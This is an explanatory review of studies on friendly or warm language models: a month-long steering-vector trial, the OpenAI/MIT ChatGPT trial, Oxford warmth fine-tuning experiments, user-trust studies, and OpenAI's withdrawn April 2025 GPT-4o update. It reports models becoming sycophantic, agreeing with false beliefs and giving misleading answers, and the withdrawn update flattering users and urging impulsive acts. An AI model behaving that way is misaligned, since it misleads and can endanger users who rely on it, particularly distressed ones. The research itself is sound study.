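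Familiarity might weaken the label's effect. Festor and colleagues suggest that people have become used to friendly AI text, which could explain why their study found a smaller penalty than earlier ones. Their participants also judged advice meant for someone else, and knowing who wrote a message may matter more to the person who needs it. In a later interview, Penn State's *Why do people prefer human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher?* (2026), Cameron said that people who used AI more often were not more willing to choose its empathy. Wenger added that AI may be most valuable when no human is available, a situation the studies did not include because people could always choose a human without any drawback. According to Festor and colleagues, Rubin and colleagues' participants had to wait for a human reply, and were willing to wait much longer for one rather than take an immediate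 reply from an AI.

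## A month with language models steered to seek or avoid a relationship

Most experiments on how language models talk to people take place in a single sitting. In spring 2025, a British team had people talk to a model every weekday for four weeks and varied how much it behaved like a friend. People liked the friendlier versions better, but this advantage shrank by more than half during the month. They also became more attached to those versions, but their emotional and social health was no better than that of people who used the colder ones. OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab varied how ChatGPT spoke in a trial of the same length and found no significant effect on loneliness or dependence.

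### Turning friendliness up and down

The British team varied a quality they called relationship-seeking. A relationship-seeking model simulates emotion, jokes, claims to have had experiences and shares things about itself, as a new friend might. A relationship-avoiding model keeps its distance and presents itself as a tool. Expressed emotion was therefore only one feature of the friendlier versions, as it was with Laura, the exercise adviser.

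Instead of relying on a prompt, the team changed the calculations inside the model, a version of Llama 3.1. A language model converts each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes the list through a series of layers, each of which recalculates it. A steering vector is a fixed list of the same length, which researchers add to the activations at one layer:

new activations = original activations + strength × steering vector

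Suppose, with invented numbers, that the activations are (0.2, −1.0, 0.5) and the steering vector is (0.4, 0.1, −0.2). At a strength of 0.5, the new activations are (0.4, −0.95, 0.4). At a strength of −1, they move in the opposite direction, to (−0.2, −1.1, 0.7). At a strength of 0, the model is unchanged.

To find the vector, the team used about 16,000 pairs of replies, one seeking a relationship and the other avoiding one. They kept the model fixed and adjusted only the vector, until adding it made the relationship-seeking replies more probable and subtracting it made the relationship-avoiding replies more probable.

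Users can also override a model's written instructions more easily than a steering vector. The team simulated users who asked the model partway through a conversation to behave like a close friend or like a tool. On a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, models that followed written instructions moved by about four points, while strongly steered models moved by less than 0.25.

Steering also had the unintended effect of raising the average score on tests of sycophancy, from 37% at a strength of −1.5 to 89% at 1.5, though it had little effect on most standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The trial used a narrower range, from −1 to 1, but people who preferred the friendlier versions may partly have enjoyed being agreed with. Warmth can also make a model less accurate, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase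 sycophancy* (2026).

### Twenty conversations

The team recruited a sample of 2,028 UK adults that resembled the census in age, gender and ethnicity. Of these, 1,996 talked with the model at least once and 1,820 reached the last session. The team randomly assigned each person to one of five steering strengths (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), with about 400 people at each.

They also randomised the topic and the model's memory. Half of the participants discussed their own wellbeing, including health, work and relationships, and the other half debated UK policies with a model that always argued in favour. For half of the participants, the model received summaries of earlier conversations, and for the rest it started afresh each day.

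Each conversation lasted five to ten minutes. Participants then rated the model from 0 to 100 on how likeable, engaging and helpful it was. On Fridays they also answered questions about their attachment to it. Before and after the month, they filled in standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social contact.

Another 1,506 people had only one session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. The team did not randomly assign people to the long or the short study, so comparisons between the studies are weaker evidence than comparisons between model versions within either one.

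For their main results, the team compared people who had the two friendlier strengths with people who had the two colder ones:

| Outcome after repeated conversations | Friendlier versions minus colder ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging the model was (0 to 100) | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was (0 to 100) | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was (0 to 100) | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0 to 100) | +5.8 |
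| Seeing the model as a friend rather than a tool (0 to 100) | +14.5 |
| Emotional health (standard deviations) | 0.00 |
| Social health (standard deviations) | +0.04 (not significant) |

None of these questions was about satisfaction. The helpfulness rating is probably the closest to a judgement that the service was good. People enjoyed the friendlier model's company more, but friendliness made no difference to how helpful they rated it.

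The 5.4-point gain in likeability is also relative to a model that the team deliberately made distant, so a company choosing between an ordinary chatbot and a friendlier one would probably see a smaller gain.

### The best dose and how its appeal faded

The moderate strength of 0.5 was the most engaging, and ratings were lower at the full strength of 1. Rahman and Desai saw a similar pattern in their trip-planning experiment, but the British trial had eight times as many people at each level, so it gives firmer evidence that a model can be too friendly.

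The team suggest that excessive displays of emotion and claims of personal experience put people off because people don't expect them from a machine. Han and colleagues similarly explained customers' indifference to a "delighted" bot.

Commercial models may already be close to the most appealing level of relationship-seeking. The team scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the ten-point scale and found that scores rose by about one point a year. The recent models were about as friendly as Llama steered at a strength of 0.3.

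The friendlier versions led by 11 points in the first session but by only 4 in the twentieth. The gap narrowed partly because people grew tired of the friendlier versions, which psychologists call habituation, and partly because they warmed to the colder ones. At that rate, the gap would have closed in about two more weeks, but the trial ended too early to tell whether it would.

Laura's users had complained that they could predict her lines. A language model writes new sentences, so repeated wording probably doesn't fully explain the fading here. People may also tire of the model's manner, or learn that nothing comes of the interest it expresses in them.

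The team also measured mood immediately before and after each conversation for people who discussed their wellbeing. The friendlier versions improved mood by about 2.5 points more than the colder ones, but this benefit also shrank over the month.

### Signs of attachment

The friendlier versions became less appealing, but people grew more attached to them. The main measure of attachment, which the team call separation distress, was how much people agreed each week with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Agreement rose over the month, even though people felt less and less understood by the model.

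The team added a behavioural test so they would not rely only on self-reports. At the end of the study, they told participants that they would shut down the servers and let them choose between saying goodbye to their AI and finishing immediately. The pay was the same either way, but saying goodbye took longer.

Overall, 44% chose to say goodbye. Their average separation distress was 65.6, compared with 35.9 for those who left without saying goodbye, so the choice seems to reflect attachment. But people with the friendlier versions were not significantly more likely to say goodbye than those with the colder ones (p = 0.387). The rate was highest at the moderate strength, but it was also high among people with the coldest model. In that group, 16% felt more negative about the AI after the goodbye, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other strengths. Some of them may have hoped for a warmer ending.

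People said goodbye more often after a month than after a single session, with an odds ratio of 2.02. The team describe this as twice as likely, but that treats the odds ratio as a ratio of probabilities. If the rate after a month is 44%, the rate after one session would be about 28%, which makes a goodbye about 1.6 times as likely after a month. This comparison is between the two studies, so it may also reflect differences between their participants.

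The friendlier versions also increased people's intention to seek companionship from AI in future by 5.8 points (95% confidence interval 3.2 to 8.5). Talking about their own wellbeing instead of politics increased it by 7.5 points. A single session had no detectable effect on this intention a month later.

### Health, and beliefs about consciousness

The team combined the questionnaires into an emotional health score and a social health score. The friendlier versions made no difference to emotional health, and the confidence interval, from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, rules out any benefit of practical importance over the month. For social health, the interval runs from −0.02 to 0.10 standard deviations.

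People who discussed their wellbeing every weekday ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy (by 0.06 standard deviations, p = 0.033). Compared with people who had only one session, those who discussed their wellbeing had about the same emotional health, and those who debated policy had better emotional health. The researchers therefore suspect that the emotional conversations took the place of something more beneficial and did no direct harm, but this relies on the comparison with the one-session group, which was not randomised.

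A month with a friendlier model also led people to rate AI assistants 11 points higher on how conscious they seem, and 4.9 points higher on questions about whether AI really is conscious and can feel emotion or pain. Most people still thought AI was not conscious, and a single session did not detectably change their view. The higher ratings for seeming conscious may partly reflect people noticing how the model talked, since the friendlier versions claimed to have experiences. This can't as easily explain the change in what people thought AI really is.

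### Liking and wanting

The team interpret these results using a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure people get from something, and wanting, the drive to go back to it. The two usually rise and fall together, but in addiction they can separate, so that someone craves a drug they no longer much enjoy. The team measured liking through ratings of how likeable and engaging the model was, and wanting through separation distress. Over the month, liking for the friendlier versions fell and wanting rose.

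They then sorted individual participants by the direction in which each measure moved:

| Change over the month | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Liking and wanting both rose | 45.2% |
| Liking fell, wanting rose | 23.0% |
| Liking and wanting both fell | 18.1% |
| Liking rose, wanting fell | 13.8% |

The team see signs of dependency in the 23% whose wanting rose as their liking fell. The sorting counts any rise or fall, however slight, so this doesn't mean that nearly a quarter of people became dependent. If the measures had moved up or down at random, a quarter of people would have been in each row.

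The comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who had a friendlier version instead of a colder one, about one more showed this pattern (p = 0.025). That test was one-sided, and a two-sided test would put the result at the 0.05 threshold. The evidence is stronger for people who had a friendlier version and also discussed their wellbeing, the combination closest to how people use companion apps. In that group, one more person in every 11 showed the pattern (p = 0.002).

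If participants wanted the chatbot, this should show in what they did as well as in their sadness at the end of the week. They had little opportunity to show it, because the team paid them to turn up and set the length of the conversations. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, looked at what people did when nobody paid them. They randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or playing word games. In the four weeks after the study, only 22% of the chatbot group went on using it, so most did not want it enough to continue. Of those who had played the word games, 62% kept playing. This was a demanding comparison because the games were popular ones, and it does not test whether a friendlier chatbot draws people back more than a colder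 one.

When companies train models, they typically have people compare or rate replies in single conversations, then adjust the model to produce more of what people preferred. The British team point out that a friendly model is most appealing in such conversations, and they suggest that this may explain why models have become more social and sycophantic.

The study's own figures support a slightly milder version of this argument. First impressions correctly predicted which versions people would still prefer after twenty sessions, but they overstated the size of the preference almost threefold. They could not show that people would grow sadder at parting or that their health would not benefit. A company that chose the highest-rated version would also end up with a moderately friendly model, the kind people became most attached to.

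### The OpenAI and MIT trial

In the other month-long trial, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 American adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to ordinary ChatGPT in text, a voice version told to be professional, or a voice version told to be more emotionally engaging, both in its intonation and in what it said. They also randomly assigned people to discuss set personal topics, such as what they were grateful for, set impersonal ones, or anything they liked.

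Fang and colleagues measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use (compulsive use that harms other parts of life). They did not use satisfaction as an outcome.

In the March 2025 version of the paper, people who used either voice seemed less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than people who used text, as long as they did not use it much. OpenAI and MIT announced these results together in OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025). Fang and colleagues later revised the analysis. The new version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports no significant effects of the voice or the type of conversation on any of the four outcomes.

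The earlier result may be partly due to how Fang and colleagues analyzed their data. They compared people who spent equal amounts of time with the chatbot, but the chatbot's form affected that time. People averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the professional voice and 6.2 with the engaging one. Someone who spent six minutes a day with text was therefore an unusually keen user, while the same time was typical with the engaging voice, so comparing the two undoes part of the random assignment.

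The revised results still showed that people who chose to spend more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, whichever version they had. But the researchers did not control how long people talked, so this link does not show that the chatbot caused the harm. Ophir, Tikochinski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy*, argue that people who were already lonely probably talked to it more. They also note that use was light, averaging 5.3 minutes a day, and that the effects were very small.

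Ophir and colleagues give the example of a lonely man called Jonny, who uses the chatbot a lot and improves, but is still lonelier than most people at the end. They argue that the analysis would count his high final score against the chatbot. This is not quite fair, because Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, so their analysis would compare Jonny with people who began about as lonely. But a questionnaire measures loneliness imperfectly, and someone whose month goes badly for other reasons may turn to a chatbot more, so Ophir and colleagues' conclusion still holds.

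### Why the two trials differ

Neither trial found that a more emotional chatbot improved people's health or made them less lonely. Attachment rose with friendliness in the British trial but did not differ between the versions of ChatGPT in the other.

The simplest explanation is that the British versions differed from one another much more than the ChatGPT versions did. The British models ranged from one that avoided any relationship to one that sought it, whereas all three forms of ChatGPT were products that a company might sell. Text may not even have been the least emotional of the three, although it was the plainest. In the joint announcement, the researchers report that text conversations contained more signs of empathy and affection, on average, than voice conversations.

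The measures differed as well. Fang and colleagues' scale of emotional dependence covers distress at being separated from the chatbot and a sense of needing it, and most people scored near the bottom. The average after the first week was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5, which left little room for a milder version of the chatbot to lower it. People can more easily admit to some sadness that the week's conversations are over than to distress or need.

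The two trials may be closer on another point. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), a second paper about the ChatGPT trial, reports that emotional support from AI changed people's preferences even when they had not chosen it. More than 40% of the conversations on set personal topics turned into emotional support. Similarly, in the British trial, a month of talking about their feelings made people expect to seek AI companionship in future.

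OpenAI's researchers ran an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions and found signs of emotional engagement in only a small minority, concentrated among a small group of heavy users. In both trials, many participants were told to have personal conversations every day, so the average results may not describe typical users or the few who are most involved.

Both trials also lacked a randomly assigned group who did not use a chatbot, so they can compare versions but can't show whether any of them was better than no chatbot. Fang and colleagues found that loneliness fell slightly across all versions, but acknowledge that holidays or the season could have caused this. Other studies that included a group without a chatbot give little reason to expect a benefit. Guingrich and Graziano found no overall difference in social health between people who chatted with Replika and people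 who played word games. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week experiment with 296 new university students, in which a supportive chatbot was no better at reducing loneliness than writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only students who texted another student became less lonely.

A larger experiment suggests that the effect may even be negative. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* that the research network CESifo followed more than 12,000 French adults for four weeks and found that conversations with a chatbot could be pleasant but leave people lonelier.

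Because both trials changed several things about the chatbot at once, they also can't show how much of any effect came from expressed emotion. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) tried to isolate empathy in a six-week study of a chatbot that coached people to be more active. Participants did not consistently perceive the empathetic version differently, but they tended to walk more with it. Laura's users, by contrast, preferred the caring version but exercised no more with it. However, 18 people dropped out of the six-week study, and if those who disliked their chatbot were more likely to leave, the remaining step counts would overstate how well that chatbot worked.

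## Language models trained to sound warm, and what it costs in accuracy

In the British trial, steering a model to be friendlier also raised its scores on tests of sycophancy. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute examined this kind of side effect directly in an April 2026 *Nature* paper. They retrained five language models to sound warm, then asked the warm and original versions the same questions. The warm versions were wrong about 7.4 percentage points more often, and the gap was wider when the user sounded sad or stated a false belief.

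Nobody rated their satisfaction with these models or their trust in them. The study measured trustworthiness, by checking whether the answers were right.

### How the team made the models warmer

The team started with about 100,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. They selected 1,617 of them, containing 3,667 replies, and balanced them across types of request such as facts, advice, creative writing and technical help. GPT-4o then rewrote every reply in a warmer style.

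The team published the instructions for this step with an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025). GPT-4o had to write like the user's "closest and most supportive friend", which included showing empathy, validating feelings and saying "we". It also had to keep every fact the same and add as little text as possible. The team compared 50 rewritten replies with the originals to check that it had done so.

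They used the rewritten replies to fine-tune GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama, Mistral Small and a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on new examples. For each example, the training program adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the rewritten reply a more probable response to the user's message.

The team measured warmth by calculating how much more likely a text was to follow words such as "My friend said" than "The stranger said". Human raters also found the retrained models warmer. Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes through the examples and then levelled off, so the team tested the models as they were after the second pass.

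### One question, two answers

The questions came from four existing tests: general knowledge, common misconceptions, disinformation such as conspiracy theories, and medical exams. The team reworded the medical questions to sound like someone asking about a relative. The models answered in their own words, GPT-4o marked the answers, and the team checked a sample of the marks against human judgements.

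In one example from the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, the models were asked whether Adolf Hitler escaped from Berlin to Argentina in 1945. The original model answered that he did not escape but killed himself in his Berlin bunker on 30 April 1945. The warm model began, "Let's dive into this intriguing piece of history together." It then wrote that many people believe he did escape, and that declassified American documents supported the idea, though there was no definitive proof.

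The warm answer never quite says that Hitler escaped, but a reader could easily conclude that historians are undecided. The training examples should not have taught the model this, since GPT-4o had instructions to keep the facts the same. According to the Oxford Internet Institute, a warm model also wrote that coughing can sometimes bring relief during a heart attack, a claim most models call a hoax. Someone who believed it could delay calling an ambulance.

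Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher suggest that the cause lies in how people write. People often soften the truth or avoid contradiction when they want to be kind, so a model trained on human text may have learned to link kind phrasing with reluctance to contradict. Fine-tuning that strengthens one could then strengthen the other. They did not test this explanation.

### How many more mistakes

The original models answered between 4% and 35% of questions incorrectly, depending on the test. The warm versions' error rates were higher by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase of 7.4 points comes from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between tests and between language models.

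The paper's abstract gives a larger figure of 10 to 30 points, which the university repeated in its press release. This is higher than the average rise on any of the four tests, so it presumably comes from particular models in less favourable conditions, and the 7.4-point average is a better summary.

The analysis covers 439,792 answers, but these came from 1,625 questions and ten versions of five models, so its p-values overstate the certainty. The better evidence is that all five models, from the smallest to the largest, became less accurate.

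### Sad users and false beliefs

The team also added remarks to the questions, in which the user expressed an emotion, expressed a relationship with the model such as closeness or admiration, explained how much depended on the answer, or stated a false belief. For example, a user asking whether the Earth is flat might add "I'm feeling down about everything lately", or "I think the Earth is flat", or both.

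| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| How much was at stake | 7.4 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Any of three emotions (happiness, sadness or anger) | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Sadness was the only emotion that clearly widened the accuracy gap. Sad users may therefore be the most likely to get wrong answers from a warm model, and they may also be the most likely to choose such a model for its sympathetic tone.

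The result for false beliefs is the study's evidence on sycophancy. The team define sycophancy narrowly as agreeing with a user's belief whether or not it is correct. The original models also made more mistakes when users stated a false belief, but the warm models were about 40% more likely to agree with it. The gap between warm and original models was already about seven points when users stated no belief, so only around four points of the 11-point gap for false beliefs reflect extra sycophancy.

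### Was warmth the cause?

Fine-tuning can damage a model regardless of the style of the examples. The team therefore trained three of the models, Qwen, GPT-4o and the larger Llama, in the same way on the same conversations, but with replies rewritten to be direct, concise and emotionally neutral. These cold models did about as well as the originals or better, with error rates between 3 points higher and 13 points lower. They were significantly more accurate than the warm models in 79% of the comparisons.

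The comparison between warm and cold models is incomplete because the team did not train cold versions of the two smallest models. They also trained the cold GPT-4o with smaller adjustments than the warm one because cold training was less stable. They acknowledge that the warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth.

Prompting models to be warm also often lowered their accuracy, though the drops were smaller and less consistent than after retraining. A prompt doesn't change a model's weights, so it cannot erase knowledge. The largest drops from prompting came when users stated a false belief, up to 14 points for Qwen and 12 for the larger Llama.

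The warm models averaged 734 characters per answer, compared with 877 for the originals, and shorter answers tended to contain more errors. But adjusting for length only reduced the average gap in error rates from 7.4 to 7.0 percentage points.

The retraining also barely changed scores on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smaller Llama lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before. A company that ran only tests like these on a warmer chatbot would probably have released it without noticing the problem.

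### The objection that retraining itself did the damage

Training on cold rewrites of the replies did no harm, but the team did not retrain any model on the original replies. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) did this with three small models. Its training data came from the same collection of conversations but included about ten times as many, 15,870. One version of each model learned from the original replies and another from warm rewrites.

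Averaging the three models' published scores gives this result:

| Test | Before retraining | After training on original replies | After training on warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 76% | 69% | 71% |
| General knowledge | 56% | 49% | 50% |
| Medical exam questions | 64% | 59% | 59% |

Scores fell by nearly the same amount whether or not the replies were warm. Shi and colleagues conclude that the root cause is the mismatch between the long, chatty conversations used for training and the short factual questions in the tests, not warmth.

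This objection is serious for small models but weaker for larger ones, because the Oxford Internet Institute team's cold versions learned from the same conversations without losing accuracy. Shi and colleagues used only models about the size of the smaller Llama, the model that lost general knowledge in the *Nature* study. They also made the misconception and medical tests multiple choice, which leaves a model less room for polite evasion than open-ended questions do.

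Some of their other results suggest that warmth itself lowers accuracy. When they gave GPT-4o-mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, the warm instructions as a prompt, its general-knowledge score fell from 73% to 62% without any retraining. Of the eight prompts they tried, the one that asked for warmth only in emotional matters and directness about facts produced the best general-knowledge score.

In a further experiment, they retrained the three small models on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests. Warm replies then changed the scores on misconceptions, general knowledge and medicine by three points at most, which supports their argument about mismatch. But scores on a test of honesty, which checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure, fell from 50% to 27% for Llama, from 31% to 22% for Qwen and from 68% to 55% for DeepSeek. When the training replies were warm only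 for emotional support, and direct, firm or professional elsewhere, all three models scored higher on honesty than their uniformly warm versions. The honesty test has only 125 questions, so its individual figures are rough.

The researchers could conclude little about sycophancy because the three models already gave the sycophantic answer about 95% of the time before retraining, which left almost no room for an increase. The larger gap for sad users is also hard to check against their results. When they surrounded questions with sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks, the ordinary Llama model's score on medical reasoning fell from 43% to 29%, partly because it sometimes directed people to crisis services instead of answering, but its score for honesty rose.

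The two studies together suggest that fine-tuning accounts for some of the lost accuracy, particularly in small models, and that uniform warmth also accounts for some. How much each contributes is unknown.

### Older models and commercial training

All five models in the *Nature* study date from 2024, and newer ones make far fewer factual mistakes. Warmth training may add fewer errors to these newer models, but factual knowledge does not prevent sycophancy, because a model can agree with a claim that it would reject if asked neutrally. Neither team tested the strongest current models, so the size of the effect in them is unknown.

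Companies may also train for warmth more carefully than Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher did. They used one common method, whereas a large company can reward a model for accuracy while training it for warmth. The researchers acknowledge this, and also that people may seldom combine a factual question with an emotional confession. But they argue that many makers of companion apps will use methods like theirs, and that these apps train on more intimate conversations, which could make the problem worse.

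They propose training models on examples of "warm but honest" disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists. Shi and colleagues' results offer some support, since matching the tone to the task did better on honesty than constant warmth. But the best of their retrained Llama models still gave the sycophantic answer about 90% of the time.

### People who believe the friendlier chatbot

A warm model's mistakes matter less if people notice them. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether a conversational manner makes people more likely to believe false information. They asked 477 people to try a supposedly new AI health assistant. Each person submitted a question from a list, received a false answer from either a highly conversational or a less conversational chatbot, and rated how credible the answer was.

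People found the more conversational chatbot more credible. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that one of the false claims was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. Liao and Sundar explain that people usually assume machines lack human intuition and judgement, but that a conversational style makes them less likely to think of this.

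The experiment measured trust through ratings, and the chatbot's conversational style included more than expressed emotion. Every participant received a false answer, so the experiment cannot show whether the conversational chatbot made people worse at telling true answers from false ones or only more trusting in general.

Some participants could also click a button to verify the answer, and nearly half of those given the choice did so. People who clicked found the information less credible, while a small warning icon made no difference. Where clicking was voluntary, some of the people who clicked may already have been suspicious, which would exaggerate the button's benefit.

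In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) asked 199 people six difficult factual questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity. A chatbot suggested an answer to each question and was wrong half of the time. Participants could look anything up, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited as a behavioural measure. Each person was randomly assigned either a neutral chatbot or a warm one, which gave the same answers with emojis, emotional words and the opening "Amazing question!"

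When the chatbot was wrong, the odds of people choosing its answer were about twice as high with the warm version (p = 0.030). Yazan and colleagues present this as warmth leading people to rely on false answers. But the warm version raised the odds almost as much when the chatbot was right (p = 0.057), so warmth seems to have made people agree with it more in general. Across all answers, the effect on agreement was not significant (p = 0.077), and neither was the effect on how many questions people got right.

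Warmth also did not detectably change whether people checked. Checking depended mostly on the person, as 82 participants visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 did so for none.

These two experiments suggest that a friendly manner makes users trust answers somewhat more, whether or not the answers are correct. Kadambi and colleagues found only a small effect of warmth on rated trust, but even a small effect adds to the harm if the warmer model is also wrong more often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plain model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong and users believe half of the wrong answers, which leaves them with 10 false beliefs. If a warm version gets 27 wrong and users believe 55% of those, they end up with about 15.

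### The flattering update that OpenAI withdrew

The British team suggested that training on people's preferences may have made models more sycophantic, and this seems to have happened at OpenAI. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model most people were then using in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On the night of Sunday 27 April, the company changed the model's prompt to limit the harm, and the next day it started restoring the previous version.

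OpenAI attributes the failure to how it trains its models. During training, it scores a model's replies on several signals, such as whether a reply is correct, safe and likely to please the user. The weights given to these signals determine which replies the model learns to produce more often.

The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest reply scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If accuracy counts for 80% of the total and approval for the rest, the honest reply scores higher, 0.82 to 0.66. If accuracy counts for only 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.78 to 0.66. OpenAI believes something like this happened because the update's changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

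Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they did not identify sycophancy. But the automated tests looked good, and users who tried the new version in a small trial seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It trusted the users' reactions and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

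This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and the company describes its diagnosis as an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so it is unclear from the account how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up signal. The account is better evidence about the limits of measuring satisfaction, because users' approval, which is close to what satisfaction ratings capture, favoured a version that OpenAI had to withdraw within days.

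OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and would block releases over behaviour problems even when users' ratings were good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Giving more weight to long-term satisfaction may help with flattery, since the appeal of friendlier models faded over a month in the British trial. It would do less about wrong answers, because users who never discover a mistake have no reason to become dissatisfied.
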